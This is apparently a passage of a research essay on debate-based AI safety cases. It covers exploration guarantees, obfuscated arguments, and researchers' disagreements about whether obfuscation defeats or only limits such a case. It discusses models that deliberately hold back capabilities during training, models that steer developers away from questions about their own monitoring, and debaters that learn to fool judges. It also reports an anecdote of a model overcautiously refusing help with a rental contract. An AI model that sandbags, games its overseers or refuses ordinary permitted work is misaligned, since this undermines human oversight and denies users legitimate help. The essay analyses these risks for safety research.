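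Kenton and colleagues report that debate training raised accuracy even when they had prompted the model to be misaligned. This is encouraging, but training may override an instruction in a prompt much more easily than an objective the model already has.

An exploration guarantee doesn't rule out a model that earns full reward in training and misbehaves later, because further exploration would not have earned that model more reward. The safety case therefore adds retraining during deployment. Buhl and colleagues also ask for a separate guarantee for the model that reviews each research paper. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists models that withhold capabilities during training as a research topic.

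### What might count as an exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas and strongly expect that a robust guarantee will need new methods for looking inside models. Some of the ideas only require watching how the models behave, so a developer could try those first.

One check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, Bob probably had no much better replies to find. Together with the soundness half of the theorem, this check can also indicate how often she is right. When Bob plays his best response, her average payoff is at most 0.132 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she still averages 0.128 after his extra training, and the margin is 0.0013, she must be answering at least 96% of questions correctly. If her average drops to 0.05 instead, Bob had been missing out on 0.078 per debate, and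 her earlier payoff was weak evidence of her accuracy.

The result can mislead if Bob never uses a certain counterargument, perhaps because he began as a copy of Alice. More training of the same kind won't reinforce an argument he never makes. The developer could repeat the test with a Bob built from a different model, but a weaker model may not know the counterargument. A drop in Alice's reward can also mislead, because Bob may have learned to fool the judge during the extra training. The developer should read a sample of the debates Bob wins only after that training.

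This test deserves priority because missed exploration by Bob is more dangerous than missed exploration by Alice. If Bob never finds a good reply, Alice's payoff rises and training seems to have gone well, whereas the developer can see her payoff fall if she never finds a good argument.

Best-of-*n* sampling can help check Alice. A trusted model, perhaps an older and weaker one, writes *n* arguments for each question, and the developer keeps the one that earns the highest reward. That reward estimates what the trusted model could achieve with more computation per question, so Alice should achieve at least as much with more training. If she earns less, she is missing arguments that even the trusted model can find.

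If Alice earns more, the developer learns only that she beats the trusted model. Suppose that model writes a stable argument once in a thousand attempts. With 64 attempts per question, it will produce one for only 6% of questions, so Alice could avoid stable arguments and still pass. Luck can also distort the comparison, because the payoff of a single debate varies by far more than 0.132, so the developer should debate the chosen argument again before counting its reward.

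Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues that used best-of-*n* sampling as a stand-in for debate training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further. There may have been little left for the critic to find, or sampling may have been unable to produce better critiques.

The developer could also train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. It might learn from records of many earlier runs, including some that stopped too soon. A prediction near zero would suggest that the debaters have little left to find. But the predictor can only learn about rewards that some run found. If every run avoided the same arguments, the predictor would confidently predict no further gains, even if those arguments would earn more reward.

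One way to examine the model's internals is to use formal heuristic explanations, which estimate how a network produces its behaviour without strictly proving it. A good explanation might show that Alice chose an argument because it earned the most reward, with nothing in the network suppressing a better one. It could still miss a small part of the network that matters only for a few questions.

Another method uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, to study how a model responds to small perturbations. The developer would look for additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. Finding such data would suggest that the model had been holding back on that kind of question. A failed search would be weaker evidence that it had not, because a much better policy may be too different from the current one for small perturbations to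 reveal it.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest experiments on models built to hack their exploration, to show that the model being assessed is unlikely to do so. A model that developed this behaviour by itself might act differently from the ones researchers built.

### When a low payoff has two explanations

If Alice gets low payoffs on some type of question, there may be no stable argument that she understands, or there may be one that training never found. In both cases, the developer sees the same low payoffs, uncertain estimates from Bob, and answers that the company has to withhold.

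Suppose Alice earns almost no reward on questions about whether a training dataset contains test items, and the developer concludes that these questions are out of scope. A stable argument might still exist that Alice may never have tried, based on three independent searches, any two of which would be enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that Alice's payoff will fall below a known threshold if the models can't break their arguments into suitable subclaims. A payoff below the threshold doesn't show that the models can't do this, because Alice's payoff also falls when she could do it but hasn't learned to.

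If the failure is accidental, the main harm is that the system answers fewer questions than it could. Exploration hacking makes the failure more serious because the model can then influence which questions the developer excludes. A model that never argues well about its own monitoring could lead the developer to conclude that debate can't handle questions about monitoring. Staff would then answer those questions by some other method, possibly a weaker one.

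The arguments that the developer collected before training can help distinguish the two explanations. If prompting had already produced a stable argument for a question, and the trained Alice earns no reward on that question, training has missed or lost the argument.

The developer can also ask people to write stable arguments for 200 questions, keep both out of training, and measure how often Alice earns the honest payoff. If she earns it on 150, the developer should ask a fresh copy of her about each subclaim in the arguments for the other 50. If the copy gets every subclaim in an argument right, Alice knew enough to make that argument, but training didn't get her to make it. Otherwise, she lacks knowledge the argument needs, and the question is out of scope for now unless she can support the answer with a different argument.

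A further check is to show Alice some of the written arguments and resume training. If her payoff on similar questions rises and stays higher against a well-trained Bob, those questions were probably in scope from the start.

For many questions, neither people nor the model will have found a stable argument, and the developer can't tell whether one exists. The safety case should exclude these questions but list them separately from those with a known obstacle, so that the developer can retry them with a later model or a better training method.

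## Judging whether obfuscation defeats the safety case or limits its scope

A developer who excludes every question without a known stable argument may end up with a safety case that covers very little. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developer wanted from debate. In the forum version of the safety case sketch, UK AISI wrote that debate would solve "outer alignment", the problem of giving a system a reward that matches what people want, if it came with exploration guarantees, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. No one has a solution that works for all questions, so obfuscation has defeated that ambition for now. It is harder to judge whether obfuscation also defeats a narrower safety case, which claims only that debate rewards correct answers to a specified class of questions.

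### The exchange of June 2025

Beth Barnes discussed this with Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post. The post presented prover-estimator debate as one way to use stability against obfuscation, and left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes doubted that the theorem should change many minds about obfuscation. She also found the paper's title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. Irving replied to her comment with "I agree with this!" and then discussed experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the title in the July 2026 version, although in the abstract they claim only to mitigate the problem.

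Pfau asked her to explain her view and suggested two reasons she might hold it. She might have known all along that obfuscation was only a completeness problem, which stops honest debaters from winning but needn't let liars win. In that case, he thought, the paper should still be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. Or she might think that the soundness proof was too weak to matter in practice, because it shows only that a fairly small Bob exists.

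Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. The post had not claimed that soundness was impossible, since a judge can get it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

Much of this disagreement is about what people believed beforehand. Someone who thought that every recursive protocol had to reward obfuscated lies would have learned a lot from the theorem. Barnes already expected that some safe rule existed, so she learned only that such a rule can also accept long arguments if they are stable.

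Pfau also thought that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect them to generalise usably from questions with checkable answers to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next. Her reply did not address this. If he is right, debate only has to make a model's existing research judgement more reliable, rather than teach it from nothing, and debate's practical value depends on how much that training costs.

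### Barnes's two hopes

Barnes described two broad hopes for dealing with obfuscated arguments. One is that they rarely come up in practice, for either of two reasons:

- It may be difficult to construct an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim. Barnes found it "definitely plausible" that her own recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.
- For anything the debaters know, there may usually be an honest argument that is compact and stable enough to win. She thought it easy to find counterexamples, such as unsupervised translation, but they might be rare, and the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics.

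At each split, the recipe needs a new statement that neither debater can settle. A debater who knows the subject well might often tell which half is false, and could then follow the flaw to the next round. Nobody has measured how often experts or models can do this.

Her other hope is for a protocol that can tell whether an argument follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding. If it does, the debaters could easily identify which branch would contain any flaw. A proof that a primality test works follows this structure, because the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a lemma is correct. They have no such concepts for judging whether a huge interval contains a factor of *N*.

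A judge with such a protocol could trust some honest arguments that are both long and unstable. The protocol would not cover every question a model can answer correctly, since some correct answers may have no supporting argument that people could understand. But it would let the judge trust many of the arguments that the stability requirement excludes. If obfuscation instead turns out to be rare, the existing protocols would exclude arguments less often without being changed.

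### The argument that obfuscation defeats the safety case

The strongest pessimistic argument combines claims about debate with a prediction about how companies will behave:

1. Some honest arguments look the same to a judge as obfuscated ones.
2. A rule that never rewards false answers therefore has to reject both.
3. The honest arguments it rejects include those for the questions that matter most.
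4. Developers will answer those questions anyway, by weaker methods.
5. The dangerous errors will therefore occur outside the safety case, which gives little protection.

Barnes comes close to this position. She and Paul Christiano published something like the first three claims in 2020, writing that many important decisions have no supporting argument of a kind one could trust. But in the 2025 exchange, she made no prediction about weaker methods and did not conclude that debate-based safety cases are hopeless. She said she was excited about more experiments to make debate work in practice, and slightly less excited about pure theory.

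The claim that some honest and obfuscated arguments look alike is well supported. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept it for unstable arguments, and infer from the human experiments that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. But some long honest arguments can be told apart from obfuscated ones, since a computer can check a formal proof with thousands of steps. We don't know how many ordinary research arguments a judge could not tell from obfuscated ones.

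A safe rule need not reject every honest argument of this kind. If an argument is only mildly fragile, the developer can collect more human judgements to check it. In the setting that Li and colleagues analyse, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* human judgements, counting the debaters' predictions of them. At a depth of four, the minimum is 73 if *ρ* is 3 at every split, which is practical, but 144,000 if *ρ* is 20. A protocol that rejects an argument also need not reject its conclusion, because Alice may find a stable argument for the same answer.

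The pessimistic argument is persuasive mainly because of its claim about important questions. Choosing an experiment and deciding whether the next system is safe both matter a great deal, and both seem hard to support with stable arguments. Against this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect *ρ* to be small wherever people reach the truth by combining many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. They also argue against trusting any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Li and colleagues say much the same.

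This reply is partly right. If the case for deploying a system fails when any one of thirty uncertain judgements is wrong, a careful company shouldn't rely on it, with or without debate. But the thirty written steps may be a poor attempt to explain an expert's well-founded confidence. The company would then be reasonable to reject the written argument, but it would still lose an answer that was probably right. So the reply supports the protocol's caution but doesn't show that the company loses little by it.

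The prediction about weaker methods is probably correct, because companies already use them. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said the leading companies' strategy combines training a model to have a generally good character, using models to help supervise models, and monitoring the results closely. He thought this could work, but found it "very dicey" and knew of no strong argument that it would.

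A company might also choose a weaker method for reasons other than obfuscation. Irving said that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. For example, a company might be able to run a method that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but would find it hard to adopt in a race with its competitors. So a company might never use debate, even for a question with a stable argument.

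Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how the company uses the answers. Suppose it needs answers to 100 questions before making a decision. Debate answers 80 of them with an error rate of 1%, and weaker methods answer the other 20 with an error rate of 20%. The company should expect about five wrong answers, compared with 20 if it had used the weaker methods throughout. If the decision would still be sound with five wrong answers, debate has made it much safer. But if all 20 answers from the weaker methods must be right, the chance of that is only about 1%, assuming the errors are independent.

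A company's decision can thus be stable or fragile in the same sense as an argument in a debate. The pessimistic argument is strongest for the decision to deploy a much more dangerous system, which may depend on a few excluded questions. It is much weaker for routine research, where a wrong answer usually wastes some time and later work may correct it.

### The argument that obfuscation only limits the scope

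The optimistic argument starts from the soundness theorem:

1. Prover-estimator debate doesn't reward false answers, even when the arguments for them are unstable.
2. A safety case has to defend only the claims it makes, so the developer can leave unstable questions out.
3. A system that reliably answers the remaining questions could still do important alignment research.
4. Better protocols will increase the number of questions that qualify.
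5. Obfuscation therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe.

The central idea, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' words, is to require stability "only for usefulness, not safety". The safety case sketch adds a restricted deployment and a possible use in alignment research.

The claim about false answers correctly describes the theorem, on average over the training questions. But a model can still give false answers even if its training method doesn't reward them. The developer therefore has to add a rule for withholding answers to unstable questions before the distinction between usefulness and safety holds in practice. Holland and colleagues likewise say that the link between success in debate and honesty depends on further assumptions about training and deployment.

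A safety case needn't cover everything. An engineer can certify a bridge for cars alone, but someone then has to keep lorries off it. Similarly, limiting a safety case to questions where honest arguments can be checked is legitimate only if the developer can enforce that limit on both the questions staff send the agent and the agent's own choices about what to do next.

The 2026 launch post of Resolution, Irving and Pfau's research organisation, describes in more detail than the sketch what AI-assisted alignment research might involve. Models would prove theorems and run experiments, while people with good research taste guided the work. Each theory would lead to predictions that experiments could test, so researchers would have two different ways to catch false progress.

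This division of labour suits a limited safety case quite well. A proof checker can verify the theorems, and many questions about whether an experiment ran correctly have stable arguments. People still make most of the judgements that debate handles badly.

Resolution also gives reasons for doubt in the same post. It says that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models lack the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers. Some mistakes will be very hard to catch in work that relies on research taste. The founders are not confident that automated alignment research will succeed in time, even if none of the AI systems are scheming. A limited system could therefore speed up human researchers, but it is much less clear that it could do enough of the research to make later systems safe.

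### Whether better protocols will widen the class

Prover-estimator debate is the best evidence that protocols can improve in this way, because it covers some arguments that are too long for doubly-efficient debate. Later work has mostly strengthened the guarantees without extending them to new questions. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved also limits what any protocol can add while treating human judgement as a black box.

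*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes another new protocol, in which a verifier questions a prover and repeatedly restores it to an earlier state. It too assumes that errors in some of the answers wouldn't change the result. Its proof-of-concept experiments use majority votes over random partial views of 50 images. The researchers selected images for which the votes would be robust enough, and the verifier could have estimated each result without a prover by sampling about as many views. The experiments therefore don't show that the protocol can handle fragile questions.

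Li and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit they identify. One is to stop treating human judgement as a black box and use some known structure in it. They find it implausible that the classical methods for doing this would work on people, but leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

The other approach is to make better use of the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits of her computing power. Barnes's hope for a protocol that recognises what the debaters understand seems to be an example of this approach. Experts can often locate a flaw because they have learned patterns in their subject, but the lower bound applies to a setting with no patterns to learn. The bound therefore doesn't rule out her hope, but it means a protocol for fragile arguments would have to assume something about what the debaters have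 learned.

UK AISI also suggested that a protocol might avoid the need for stability by aiming for honesty instead of correctness. A system would then have to report what it believes, and an honest mistake would not count against it. This might let the system answer more questions, but the developer would have to show separately that honest mistakes are rare or harmless.

On present evidence, a developer shouldn't assume that a better protocol will arrive in time to cover the excluded questions.

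### Irving and Pfau on generalisation

If Pfau is right about generalisation, the weaker methods for excluded questions may still work reasonably well. A model trained by debate on stable questions might also give good answers to unstable ones, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Irving is more doubtful. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had the same disagreement at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving objected that all the available data comes from systems at or below human level, and that behaviour could change when systems become much more capable than the people supervising them.

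One of his examples is Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. He also pointed out that a Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns bad habits and then loses badly to a strong one. A debater trained against a weak judge could similarly learn whatever persuades that judge.

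The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better than Sparrow did around 2022. Irving agreed that they might, but said that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a rental contract because it mistook his question for something like a cyberattack. This shows that a strong model can still apply a rule badly in an unfamiliar case, though it is only one anecdote and concerns excessive caution rather than dishonesty.

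The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Pfau was talking about current models and usable answers, while Irving was mainly worried about superintelligence. The system in the safety case sketch is only somewhat better than people at AI research, so Pfau's expectation is more relevant to it than to a far stronger system. A developer would still need separate evidence of generalisation, and could look for it by training a model by debate on stable questions alone and then testing it on unstable ones whose answers became known later.

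Irving also argued that safety should require more evidence than capability. A company eventually notices and fixes poor generalisation that makes a model less capable, but it may not get another chance if poor generalisation makes a very powerful model misaligned. A good record on ordinary research questions is therefore not enough to justify relying on generalisation for the question of whether to deploy such a model.

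In 2026, Irving still regarded obfuscation as unsolved. He thought that other supervision methods, including Anthropic's constitutional AI, had "a pretty good shot" at running into it if companies used them on superintelligent systems. But he continued to work on these methods, and his best guess was that a combination would succeed. That combination would include scalable oversight (the family of methods that includes debate), a better understanding of how models learn, and research on the stable personalities that models acquire in training.

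Resolution's founders likewise wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed. They called debate useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, so they don't treat obfuscation as the only serious obstacle. Their position fits neither argument completely, because they regard debate as worth pursuing but don't expect it to provide enough assurance on its own.

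### What the researchers agree on and what nobody has measured

Barnes, Pfau and Irving all accept that a judge can avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by rejecting some honest ones too. Barnes and Irving also agree that better experiments are needed, and the short debates that researchers tested in 2026 have not met that need.

The optimistic argument is stronger on what a safety case may claim. Obfuscation doesn't invalidate a case that covers only stable questions, if the developer can enforce that restriction and support the other claims about judges, training and deployment. The value of such a case depends on facts that researchers could investigate but have not yet measured.

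| Unmeasured fact | Result that would favour a limit | Result that would favour defeat | How a developer could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many important questions have stable arguments that the model understands | Most do | Few do, even after many attempts | Expand arguments for a sample of real research questions |
| How easily trained debaters produce obfuscated arguments | They rarely manage it, or opponents can locate the flaws | They learn it in many subjects | Train debaters to win deep debates on questions with known answers |
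| How well debate training carries over to excluded questions | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls, or errors favour one outcome | Test on unstable questions whose answers later became known |
| How much the company's decisions depend on excluded answers | Decisions survive several wrong answers | One wrong answer can reverse a major decision | List the answers behind past decisions and see which ones could have reversed them |

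The developer should weight questions by their consequences, because a simple count could mislead. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions qualify, but the other five determine whether the company deploys its next system. The safety case would cover nearly all of the agent's work but leave the most dangerous decision to other methods. The same coverage would be quite good if the other five determined only which of several harmless projects to try first.
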